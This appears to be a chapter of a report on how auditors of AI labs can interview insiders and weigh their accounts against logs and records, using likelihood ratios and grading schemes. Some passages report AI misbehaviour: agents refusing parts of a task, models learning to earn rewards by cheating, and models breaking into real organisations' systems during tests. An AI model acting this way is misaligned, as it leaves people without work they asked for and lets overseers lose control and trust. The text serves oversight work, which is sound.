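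No manager or company lawyer should attend interviews. A company's lawyer represents the company, so an employee who speaks in front of one is in effect speaking to the employer. Two interviewers are better than one, because one can take notes while the other asks questions, and they can compare how they understood the answers. The NRC has at least two assessors collect information independently from each part of a nuclear plant.

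The interview's location matters too. Bedarf and Litkowski advise against interviewing welfare recipients in the welfare office, where they may leave out criticism for fear of being overheard. A glass-walled meeting room at a lab and a video call on a company laptop have the same drawback.

The auditor should keep the notes on a system the company can't read, replace names with codes, and store the key to the codes somewhere else. In an older draft of its focus group guidance, the NRC has its assessors tell participants that it will destroy its records of who took part after the session. An auditor may need to go back to a witness, so it makes more sense to destroy the key after the report comes out.

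Bedarf and Litkowski distinguish confidentiality from anonymity. An interviewer who promises confidentiality could connect a name with an answer but agrees not to. Anonymity means the interviewer doesn't know who gave which answer, so it isn't possible in a face-to-face interview.

Confidentiality is hard to guarantee in a team of five. If a report cites "a tester" who saw the run stop on day six, managers have at most five people to consider, and probably fewer once they check who was at work that day. The NRC qualifies its promise not to attribute information to individuals with the phrase "to the extent possible". An AI auditor should likewise tell engineers that the report won't name them but that their manager may guess who spoke.

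The auditor can make the engineer harder to identify by describing them as one of the 30 people who worked on the release, and by letting them veto any passage that relies on their account. Often the best protection is to treat the account as a lead and cite other evidence. The auditor can request the logs of every test that year, find the log of the short test, and cite it without mentioning an interview. Requesting only that log would reveal to the company that someone had talked.

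Surveys can also expose people. If a lab publishes the average answer for all 100 staff and the average for the 95 outside the testing team, anyone can work out the average for the five people on that team.

### Wording the questions

Auditors should ask about a specific occasion before asking general questions, as a GAO guide to questionnaires also advises. Someone who has just called the lab's testing excellent may feel obliged to describe a test that supports that claim. The auditor might start with "Tell me about the last model you tested", ask when the run started and stopped, then ask whether that was typical, and leave opinions about the lab until the end.

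Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly ask interviewees whether they know of anyone who raised a concern and got a bad response and, if so, to describe what happened. They also ask how confident interviewees are that the plant will deal with concerns, and why.

Bedarf and Litkowski cite research in which wording changed the results by as much as 50 per cent. They describe several common faults, which are easy to commit when asking about the invented test:

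| Bad question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "You ran the full ten days that the policy requires, didn't you?" | It supplies the acceptable answer | "How long did the last test you worked on run, and what could I look at to check?" |
| "Was the test thorough, and did managers take the results seriously?" | It asks two things but leaves room for one answer | "Which planned parts of the test didn't run, if any?" Then, separately: "What did managers do when they got the results?" |
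| "How worried were you by the reckless decision to cut the test short?" | It assumes that someone cut the test, calls the decision reckless and allows only degrees of worry | "Was the time for testing much too short, a little too short, about right, a little too long or much too long?" |

The question about a "reckless decision" leads people towards an alarming answer, while the other two bad questions make it easy to give a reassuring one. An interviewer with strong opinions about AI companies may notice only one of these faults.

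Every question should allow "I don't know", because people who have to guess often guess badly. Questions about probability need options across the whole range, such as under 1 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent, 10 to 50 per cent and over 50 per cent. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff grouped everything below 50 per cent into one option.

Reassuring and alarming answers should get the same follow-up questions: How do you know? Who else saw it? Is there a record? In its survey, Anthropic followed up only with the five people who had given unwelcome answers. Tone can make even a carefully worded question leading, and Bedarf and Litkowski warn that a sigh or a change of voice reveals what the interviewer thinks.

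The auditor should then try the questions on a few people and ask them afterwards what they thought each one meant. Bedarf and Litkowski think a dozen trials or fewer can be enough for a survey of under 500 people. Since a lab has few safety testers, former testers are a sensible choice for the trials. If one of them asks whether "the test" includes outside experts' work, the question needs rewriting.

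### Helping a witness remember

Psychologists developed the *cognitive interview* in the 1980s to help police question witnesses. It relies on a few techniques:

- The witness pictures the surroundings and recalls their own mood before describing the event.
- The witness reports everything, including fragments and details that seem trivial, while the interviewer avoids interrupting.
- The witness goes through the events again in a different order, for example backwards.
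- In the original version, the witness also describes the event from another person's viewpoint.

The auditor could ask the engineer where they were working on day six, what was on the screen and who was messaging them. The engineer could then recount events backwards from the release announcement. Reversing the order may stop them from reciting how a test usually goes.

Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), in *The Cognitive Interview*, pooled the results of 46 published articles. People given a cognitive interview reported far more correct details than people given a comparison interview (an effect size of 1.20). If the numbers of details follow bell curves, the average person given a cognitive interview reports more correct details than about 88 per cent of the comparison group. People given a cognitive interview also made slightly more errors (an effect size of 0.24), but were no more likely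 to invent details.

The cognitive interview therefore produces more information, but each detail is about as likely to be right as it would be without it. In an earlier set of studies, 85 per cent of details were correct with the cognitive interview and 82 per cent without it, so the auditor still has to check the details that matter.

These were laboratory experiments, mostly with people who had no reason to hide anything. The method helps people who want to remember, but it probably does little with a manager who is reluctant to share what they know. An auditor can leave out the step that asks people to describe events from someone else's viewpoint, because it invites guesses about what others saw. Memon and colleagues found that including studies of modified versions of the method did not change the size of the effects.

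A second interview is often worthwhile. Odinot, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Are two interviews better than one?*, found that witnesses recalled new details the second time, with little loss of overall accuracy. The number of correct details didn't depend on whether the same person conducted both interviews. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an engineer who mentions something new in the second interview has made it up.

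After an incident with many witnesses, the auditor may not reach them all before they discuss it with each other. A review by Horry et al. (2020) found that a written version of the cognitive interview, which people complete on their own, typically produces more correct details but also more incorrect ones. This may be because people become more willing to report things they aren't sure about. An auditor who uses it could ask people to mark the details they would be surprised to get wrong.

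### Getting at a hunch

The cognitive interview brings out what happened, but a tester's most valuable knowledge may be the feeling that a set of results looked "too clean". The *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders, is designed for this kind of expertise. The interviewer and the expert go over one difficult incident several times:

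1. The expert tells the story without interruption.
2. Together they draw a timeline and mark each point where the expert made a judgement or could have acted differently.
3. At each of those points, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, expected and considered doing.
4. The interviewer then changes the facts. What would a newcomer have missed? What would have changed the expert's mind?

The tester might realise on the third pass that ten runs had given exactly the same score, although scores normally vary a little between runs. This turns the hunch into a claim that the auditor can check in the logs.

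Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) used the method with nurses who could often tell when a premature baby was developing an infection. The nurses described many of the signs they relied on, some of which weren't in the medical literature.

People can also explain a judgement with plausible reasons that had no influence on it, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. The auditor should therefore trust the tester's account of what they noticed more than their explanation of why it mattered, and treat answers to "what if" questions as guesses. It also helps to go through the old results together at the tester's desk. Gomez and colleagues list such walkthroughs, along with interviews and documents, as the main methods for auditing how a company is governed.

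### Questions people would rather not answer

Some people will never tell an interviewer that they signed off a test they knew was incomplete, whatever the interviewer promises. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed a way to estimate how common such behaviour is without learning who has done it.

Each person spins a spinner where the interviewer can't see it. With probability *p* it points to "I have signed off an incomplete test", and otherwise it points to "I have never signed off an incomplete test". The person says only "yes" if the statement is true of them or "no" if it isn't. A "yes" might therefore come from someone who has never signed off an incomplete test.

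Let π be the share of people who have signed off an incomplete test, and λ the share who answer yes. People can answer yes in two ways. Either they have done it and the spinner points to the first statement, or they haven't and it points to the second:

λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives λ = π(2p − 1) + 1 − p, so:

π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

Suppose *p* is 0.75 and 40 per cent of 200 respondents answer yes. The estimated share who have signed off an incomplete test is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ (1.5 − 1) = 0.30, or 30 per cent.

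The spinner makes the estimate less precise. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) gives the variance of the estimate as λ(1 − λ) ÷ n(2p − 1)² in the notation used here, where *n* is the number of respondents. Its square root, the standard error, is about 7 percentage points in this example. A direct question that everyone answered truthfully would have a standard error of about 3 points, and a survey using the spinner would need roughly 900 respondents to match that.

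The spinner is worth using only if enough people would lie when asked directly. With 200 respondents and a true figure of 30 per cent, it gives the better estimate on average if more than about a fifth of the people who had signed off an incomplete test would deny it if asked directly. This assumes that everyone answers honestly when using the spinner.

The method is useless for a small team. Even if all eight of the lab's safety testers took part, the spinner's randomness alone would give a standard error of about 31 percentage points.

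The spinner also gives less privacy than it seems to. In the example, a manager who saw one person's "yes" could revise the probability that this person had signed off an incomplete test from 30 to 56 per cent. Moving *p* closer to 0.5 protects people better but makes the survey's estimate less precise, and at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information.

Some versions don't need a spinner. DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a survey about doping in which people answered yes automatically if their mother was born between January and April. The researchers knew how common those birthdays are, so they could estimate how many of the others had said yes. A mother's birthday would suit a lab better than the employee's own, which is in the company's records.

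A *list experiment* hides each person's answers in a total. The researcher randomly splits people into two groups. One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I have worked here for more than a year", and the other gets the same four plus "I have signed off an incomplete test". Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, the difference suggests that 30 per cent have signed off an incomplete test.

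List experiments are easier to explain than spinners but even less precise. With 100 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points. They also fail to protect anyone for whom all five statements are true, since an answer of "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true.

Researchers have tested these methods in cases where they knew the truth, with mixed results:

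- Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked Mississippi voters about a 2011 referendum on abortion and compared the answers with the official count. Direct questions badly underestimated the "no" vote. A list experiment came closer, and randomised response came closer still.
- Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) surveyed people in Germany whom courts had convicted of minor offences. Only about six in ten admitted it, whether they answered directly or by randomised response.
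- Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) asked about traits that almost nobody has, such as having received a donated organ. A popular variant of randomised response produced a noticeable number of false positives, probably because some people misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly.

A higher estimate of bad behaviour therefore isn't always more accurate. An auditor who uses either method should add a question with a known answer, such as whether the person joined in the past year, and distrust the results if the estimate for that question is far from the company's records. For most labs, a plain anonymous survey of all staff and private interviews with the testing team will be more useful than either method.

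### Contracts, access and legal powers

An auditor's contract with the company can include most of these arrangements. It should give the auditor the full staff list and the right to interview staff privately, and forbid the company from asking staff what they said. It should also release staff in writing from their confidentiality duties for anything they tell the auditor. A verbal assurance may not be enough, since one of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

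Staff also need to know what could happen to their testimony. In METR's 2026 pilot, companies could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Under such terms, an employee could take a risk by speaking up and never see the testimony published. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The auditor can allow this by showing the company the draft findings but not the interview notes.

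A researcher without access to the lab has to build a staff list from published papers, professional networking sites and introductions. Introductions lead to friends of friends, who often share an opinion, so the researcher should record who introduced whom. Current staff may be breaking a contract by answering, so the researcher should tell them this at the start, avoid asking for technical secrets and contact them on their personal devices.

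Researchers can rarely protect their notes from a court. An oral history project at Boston College promised former IRA members that their interviews would stay secret until they died, but American courts made the college hand over some of the interviews for a murder investigation in Northern Ireland. The safest course is to record names only when the research needs them.

Researchers can also send questions to the company, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) did for its safety index. The answers are the company's own claims and may not cover all staff. The institute told companies whose whistleblowing policies differ by region to answer for the policy that applies to most of their frontier AI staff, so a company with most of those staff in California could describe a good policy there and leave out a worse one in London.

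A regulator with legal powers can demand documents and, if the law allows, compel a witness to answer under oath. Unlike an auditor or a researcher, it can also punish retaliation. But a witness who is forced to answer will probably bring a lawyer and answer as narrowly as possible. If the company pays for that lawyer, or the lawyer also represents the company, the witness may be afraid to criticise it. The regulator should offer every witness a separate, private conversation and make clear that they can choose their own lawyer.

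It helps to keep conversations about culture separate from investigations of wrongdoing. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally don't use their safety-culture interviews to investigate specific allegations. A focus group participant who wants the NRC to act on a particular concern can contact the inspectors privately, and the agency then handles that concern under a separate procedure.

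## How should an insider's account be weighed against documents and behaviour?

Suppose the engineer tells the auditor in a private interview that the invented lab's ten-day test stopped on day six, and the manager says in another that the team completed it. Both seem sincere. To judge between them, the auditor has to compare their accounts with records of the work, such as logs, messages and dates.

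### A check for each kind of claim

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and the allocation of computing power as well as interview staff. The most useful record depends on the claim:

| What an employee says | Where to look first | How that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "The test stopped on day six" | The test log | The run may have continued under another name |
| "Every model gets the full review" | Release checklists for the last several launches | People may have ticked the boxes afterwards |
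| "The safety team can delay a launch" | Decision records, for who objected and what happened next | Staff may drop an objection before anyone writes it down |
| "Managers knew about the problem" | Messages from the days before the launch | Awkward conversations move to phone calls |
| "My team can't get enough computing power" | What the team requested and what it received | Teams may ask for more than they need |
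| "Safety work is losing people" | Staff numbers for each team, month by month | A reorganisation can change people's teams but not their work |
| "We never rush a release" | The dates when the lab finished, tested and launched each model | Good tools can make a short test thorough |
| "Our safeguards work" | Incident records, including who found each problem | A short list may mean that few people were looking |

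An auditor can check claims about staff attitudes, which logs don't record, against behaviour. If an employee says that colleagues treat safety tests as a formality, the auditor can look for tests that a model failed and see whether the launch plans changed. If the employee makes a forecast, the auditor can check the observations it is based on and the accuracy of any earlier forecasts the employee wrote down.

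A company's actions are usually better evidence of its priorities than its statements, particularly when those actions require a sacrifice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several actions of this kind. In February the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model had learned to earn rewards by cheating. In April it froze changes to its production training environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

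Outsiders currently have only the company's word for these actions, but code histories and staffing records could confirm them. The actions are harder to interpret. Anthropic froze the environments because faults were appearing faster than it could fix them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using. The freeze is therefore evidence both that Anthropic will stop work for safety reasons and that its training had got into a poor state.

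### Documents written to reassure

An auditor has reason to be careful about starting with the lab's written policy. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often set up departments and procedures because outsiders expect them, then keep these formal structures separate from the daily work. Outsiders see a properly run organisation, staff carry on as before, and everyone avoids inspecting too closely, so the arrangement can continue without anyone lying.

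A lab could have a risk committee that meets every month and keeps good minutes, while three executives make the real launch decision in a late-night chat. An auditor who compared an engineer's account only with the committee's minutes would be missing the discussion that led to the launch. Formal structures can still matter, because an engineer can cite a written rule when objecting to a launch, and a published promise can give legal protection to someone who complains that the lab broke it.

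Plans for emergencies are especially hard to judge, because staff may never have carried them out. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke called some of them "fantasy documents" and argued that organisations use them to persuade the public, and sometimes themselves, that they can control a disaster. One of his cases is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, which treated such a spill as a bigger version of the small ones crews had already handled. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, equipment that should have arrived within about five hours took more than twice as long.

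If a lab has a plan to shut down a misbehaving model within an hour, the auditor should ask when staff last tried it and how long it took. A log of a drill that took three hours is more useful than a well-written plan, and a lab that has run such a drill probably takes the plan more seriously than one that never has.

Executives' public statements can be even further from the daily work. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It thought stated commitments were a poor guide to safety practice because the leaders' reassuring messages didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

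That is a good reason not to accept a promise as proof of practice, but it is weaker evidence about the practice itself, since a company might lobby against a safety bill and still run every test in full. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, although a panel of seven outside experts did the grading. An executive's alarming speech deserves the same caution as a reassuring one, because neither shows what the lab's testers did.

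### What Anthropic's staff hadn't noticed

Sometimes nobody inside a company knows that practice has drifted from policy. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed several failures of this kind, including an eleven-month gap in the bioweapon filters on its human-feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's previous report, in February, hadn't considered those platforms as a source of risk at all. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

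If an auditor had asked in February whether the filters covered everyone using the models, a well-informed employee could honestly have said yes. The monitoring records would have appeared consistent with that answer, because the logging of suspicious conversations was also off. An auditor who found no suspicious entries might have taken that as a sign that nobody had misused the models.

The full transcripts still existed, however. Anthropic used another of its models to search every message people had sent, and the search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still thought the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

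The trading site Webull describes two more failures from the August report. AI agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed for three days. The model's written reasoning also influenced its reward in at least an estimated 2.7 per cent of training episodes. METR had asked about this kind of training pressure in 2025. Anthropic traced such accidents to several faulty settings, which staff could easily have missed.

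Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms. The resulting record might read "reviewed, no problem", but that is only the reviewer's opinion. Similarly, if the manager ticked "test complete" on a release checklist after reading the one-page summary, the tick can't corroborate the manager's account, because both come from the manager.

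Automatic logs avoid this problem, but someone has to read them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of its own past tests, where it found three cases of its models breaking into real organisations' systems. Until then, an Anthropic employee could have sincerely denied that this had happened, even though the evidence was in the company's files.

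Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found in it a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The blogger thezvi took the episode as a reason to doubt Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because the company had started looking only after a competitor's disclosure.

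Outside testing in 2026 also found gaps in a lab's internal monitoring, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

It also matters who compares the company's account with its records. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave one of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and misstatements. The model's review called the section it covered candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level.

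Letting a model check a report on its own developer's models is an obvious conflict of interest, as the review acknowledged. But the model had access to far more than METR's outside reviewers. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument made sense, but they couldn't check its facts against the underlying records.

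### How much one account should change the auditor's mind

The auditor can combine accounts and records of such uneven quality by using likelihood ratios. A *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that the test ended early, and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the rumour leads the auditor to put the chance that the test ended early at 20 per cent. The engineer who ran the test then says that it did. The auditor thinks there was a 30 per cent chance that the engineer would say this if it were true, since engineers often keep quiet, and a 2 per cent chance if it were false, which allows for a mistake, a misunderstanding or a grudge.

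Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the test would have ended early in 200, and in 60 of those the engineer would say so. It would have run in full in the other 800, and in 16 of those the engineer would wrongly say that it ended early. The auditor is in one of the 76 situations in which the engineer reports an early end, and the engineer is right in 60 of them, or 79 per cent.

There is a quicker way to do this with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

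odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A 20 per cent chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.02 = 15, so the new odds are 0.25 × 15 = 3.75. The auditor converts these odds back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 3.75 ÷ 4.75, or 79 per cent.

Suppose instead that the auditor hears only from the manager, who says the team completed the test. A manager would say this 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 70 per cent of the time if it were false, perhaps because the one-page summary left out the test's length. The likelihood ratio for an early end is 0.7 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. The chance that the test ended early falls only from 20 to about 16 per cent, because the manager would probably have said the same thing either way.

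If the auditor hears both accounts and treats them as independent, the odds are 3.75 × 0.74, which gives a probability of about 73 per cent, so the two opposing accounts don't cancel out.

An independent log could settle the matter. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of showing an early stop if the test ended early, and a 5 per cent chance if the test ran in full, for example because the recording software crashed. The likelihood ratio is 18. If the log shows an early stop, the probability that the test ended early rises from 79 per cent, based on the engineer's account, to about 98.5 per cent. If it shows ten full days, the probability falls to about 28 per cent. In that case the auditor should go back to the engineer, who may know that the machines sat idle from day six with the log still running.

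The colleague who heard about the test over lunch adds almost no evidence. Once the engineer has told this story, the colleague will repeat it whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An auditor who mistook the colleague for a second eyewitness and multiplied by 15 again would count one observation twice and get 98 per cent, almost the same as the figure with the log.

### What happens if the numbers are wrong

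Different assumptions can change the result a great deal:

| Assumption changed | Engineer alone | Engineer and a log showing an early stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 per cent | 98.5 per cent |
| The auditor starts at 5 per cent instead of 20 | 44 per cent | 93 per cent |
| The chance of a false report by the engineer is 10 per cent instead of 2 | 43 per cent | 93 per cent |
| The chance that the engineer reports a real early stop is 10 per cent instead of 30 | 56 per cent | 96 per cent |
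| The chance that the log shows a false early stop is 40 per cent instead of 5 | 79 per cent | 89 per cent |
| The auditor starts at 5 per cent and the chance of a false report is 10 per cent | 14 per cent | 74 per cent |

The engineer's account alone could justify anything from mild suspicion to near confidence that the test ended early, depending largely on the chance of a false report. If that chance is 1 per cent, the probability that the test ended early is 88 per cent, but if it is 10 per cent, the probability falls to 43 per cent. The auditor has almost no way to know the chance of a false report, and nobody has measured how often engineers at AI labs wrongly report that a test ended early.

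An audit report that printed "79 per cent" would therefore seem far more precise than it is. The calculation helps more with deciding what to do next. Here it shows that an hour spent getting the log is more useful than a week spent collecting opinions about the engineer's character. The auditor also has to estimate how likely the engineer would be to make the statement if it were false, which people easily forget when an account is vivid or confirms what they already believe.

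### What makes an account stronger

Firsthand knowledge mainly reduces the chance of an honest mistake. An engineer who watched the run stop is less likely to be wrong than one who came back from leave and found the machines idle. The auditor should therefore ask "How do you know?" and revise the 2 per cent figure based on the answer.

Specific details help because someone can check them. Suppose the engineer says, before anyone has seen the log, that the run stopped on day six, and the log shows the same. Someone inventing an early stop could have named any of nine days, so they would be fairly unlikely to match the log by luck. But an unchecked detail deserves little extra weight. People can remember or invent vivid details that are wrong, and "It stopped on day six because the launch team took our machines" could be false in more ways than "It stopped early".

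*A statement against interest* is one that hurts the person making it. American courts accept some of these even when the speaker isn't available to testify, on the theory that people rarely invent facts that damage themselves. Suppose the manager admitted that the test ended early. The auditor might put the chance of such an admission at 10 per cent if the test did end early and 0.2 per cent if it didn't. That likelihood ratio of 50 would raise the auditor's estimate that the test ended early from 20 per cent to about 93.

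By the same reasoning, a reassuring account can be strong evidence. Suppose another engineer on the test, who has resigned in anger and is suing the lab, says that it ran for all ten days. If the chance of hearing this were 50 per cent when the test ran in full and 5 per cent when it didn't, the probability of an early end would fall from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. The manager's reassurance is weak evidence because managers usually say such things, not because it favours the lab.

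It can be hard to tell what someone's interest is. A manager might confess to a small shortcut to draw attention away from a larger one, and a company might disclose some failures to make the rest of its report more believable. The failures in Anthropic's August report, like the incidents OpenAI described to METR, are believable, but the list may be incomplete. thezvi found the report moderately encouraging, but only on the assumption that Anthropic hadn't silently left out the worst. Anthropic did completely redact one incident that Mythos 5's review described as among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave.

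Witnesses also influence each other. If a second engineer who watched the run independently says that it ended early, the auditor can multiply the odds by 15 again and reach a probability of about 98 per cent. Often, though, the two engineers will have talked, and the auditor then has to estimate how likely the second account is given that the first engineer has already told the same story. If the second account is 60 per cent likely when the story is true and 40 per cent likely when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises from 79 to about 85 per cent.

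Witnesses who have never spoken to each other may still depend on the same faulty instrument. Suppose everyone on the team followed the test on one dashboard, which had a 1 per cent chance of showing that the test had stopped when it was still running. They would all honestly report what they saw. But if the auditor initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the test had stopped, no number of these witnesses could justify more than about 96 per cent confidence. The same limit would apply to a log that takes its data from the dashboard.

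### Grading sources with letters and numbers

Intelligence agencies have long used a simpler method that needs no probabilities. The Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed around the start of the Second World War, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
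| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: can't be judged | 6: can't be judged |

The system is useful mainly because it rates the person separately from the claim. The auditor has never dealt with the engineer before, so the engineer starts as an F, which means "unknown", not "bad". If the log confirms the early stop, the report is rated F1. If an executive with an excellent record made a claim that contradicted every log, it would be rated A5.

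In practice, people have trouble grading a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its information. In a 1968 study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that the great majority of reports had matching grades, such as B2 or C3. Either reliable sources almost always gave similarly credible information, or the graders let one judgement decide the other. Michael Samet (1975) asked army officers what probabilities they attached to the labels and found that their answers differed considerably, so one officer might have called a report "probably true" when another would have called it "possibly true".

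Irwin and Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), criticise the scales that intelligence analysts use to grade sources and information for being vague and for treating reliability as a fixed property of a source. An engineer who says executives cut a safety test short may be reliable about how long the test ran but not about why executives wanted it to end. The top credibility grade, Grade 1, is for information "confirmed" by other sources. If an analyst counts a colleague who is only repeating the engineer's claim as an "other source", the claim could be graded as confirmed without any new evidence.

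The grades may still help an auditor sort a long list of claims, but a short note beside each grade would prevent most of these mistakes. A note such as "Watched the run stop, no known grudge, log requested on Tuesday" takes little longer to write than "C3", and another auditor can dispute its details.

### Opening an inquiry, publishing a finding, imposing a penalty

How sure the auditor needs to be depends on the next step. Opening an inquiry requires the least evidence, because it takes little effort and doesn't involve accusing anyone. If catching a shortened test is worth 20 times the effort of an inquiry, the auditor should open one whenever the chance of finding a shortened test is above 1 in 20. The rumour alone meets that standard. A single anonymous account can too, even before the auditor decides whether to believe it.

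Publishing a finding requires much stronger evidence, because a false one harms people and is hard to take back. Suppose publishing a false finding does nine times as much harm as withholding a true one. The auditor should then publish only if the finding is more than 90 per cent likely to be true. The engineer's account alone doesn't raise the probability that high, but the account and the log together do.

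A reassuring finding should meet the same standard. After hearing only from the manager, the auditor thinks there is an 84 per cent chance that the test ran in full. That is too low to publish "The lab completed its test", although many reviewers would probably be more comfortable publishing it than an accusation with equally weak support.

When the lab sees the draft findings, it may be able to show that the run continued elsewhere. The auditor should publish only what the evidence supports. The log is evidence that the run stopped on day six, but not that managers stopped it to meet a launch date. If the auditor thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that managers had this motive, given that the run stopped early, the chance that it stopped early and for this reason is about 69 per cent, which is too low to publish. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions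 they depend on and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true, because AI systems change so often.

To penalise a lab, a regulator has to prove that the lab broke a rule that applied to the test, as well as what happened, and sometimes also what its managers knew. American civil cases usually require only that a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator could be 98.5 per cent sure that the test stopped on day six and still have no case if no law or published promise required it to run for ten days.

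A regulator may also be unable to use everything it knows, because a company facing a penalty can usually challenge the evidence against it. An auditor can rely on an engineer who wants to stay anonymous, but if the engineer won't testify, the regulator may have only the log. On the illustrative numbers, the log alone gives about 82 per cent. The regulator should therefore ask the lab to preserve its logs as soon as an inquiry opens, before routine deletion removes them.

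In the meantime, the auditor or regulator can ask the lab to rerun the full ten-day test under observation, without first deciding whether to believe the engineer or the manager. The rerun could reveal a dangerous ability that the first run missed, though it wouldn't settle whether the first run ended early.
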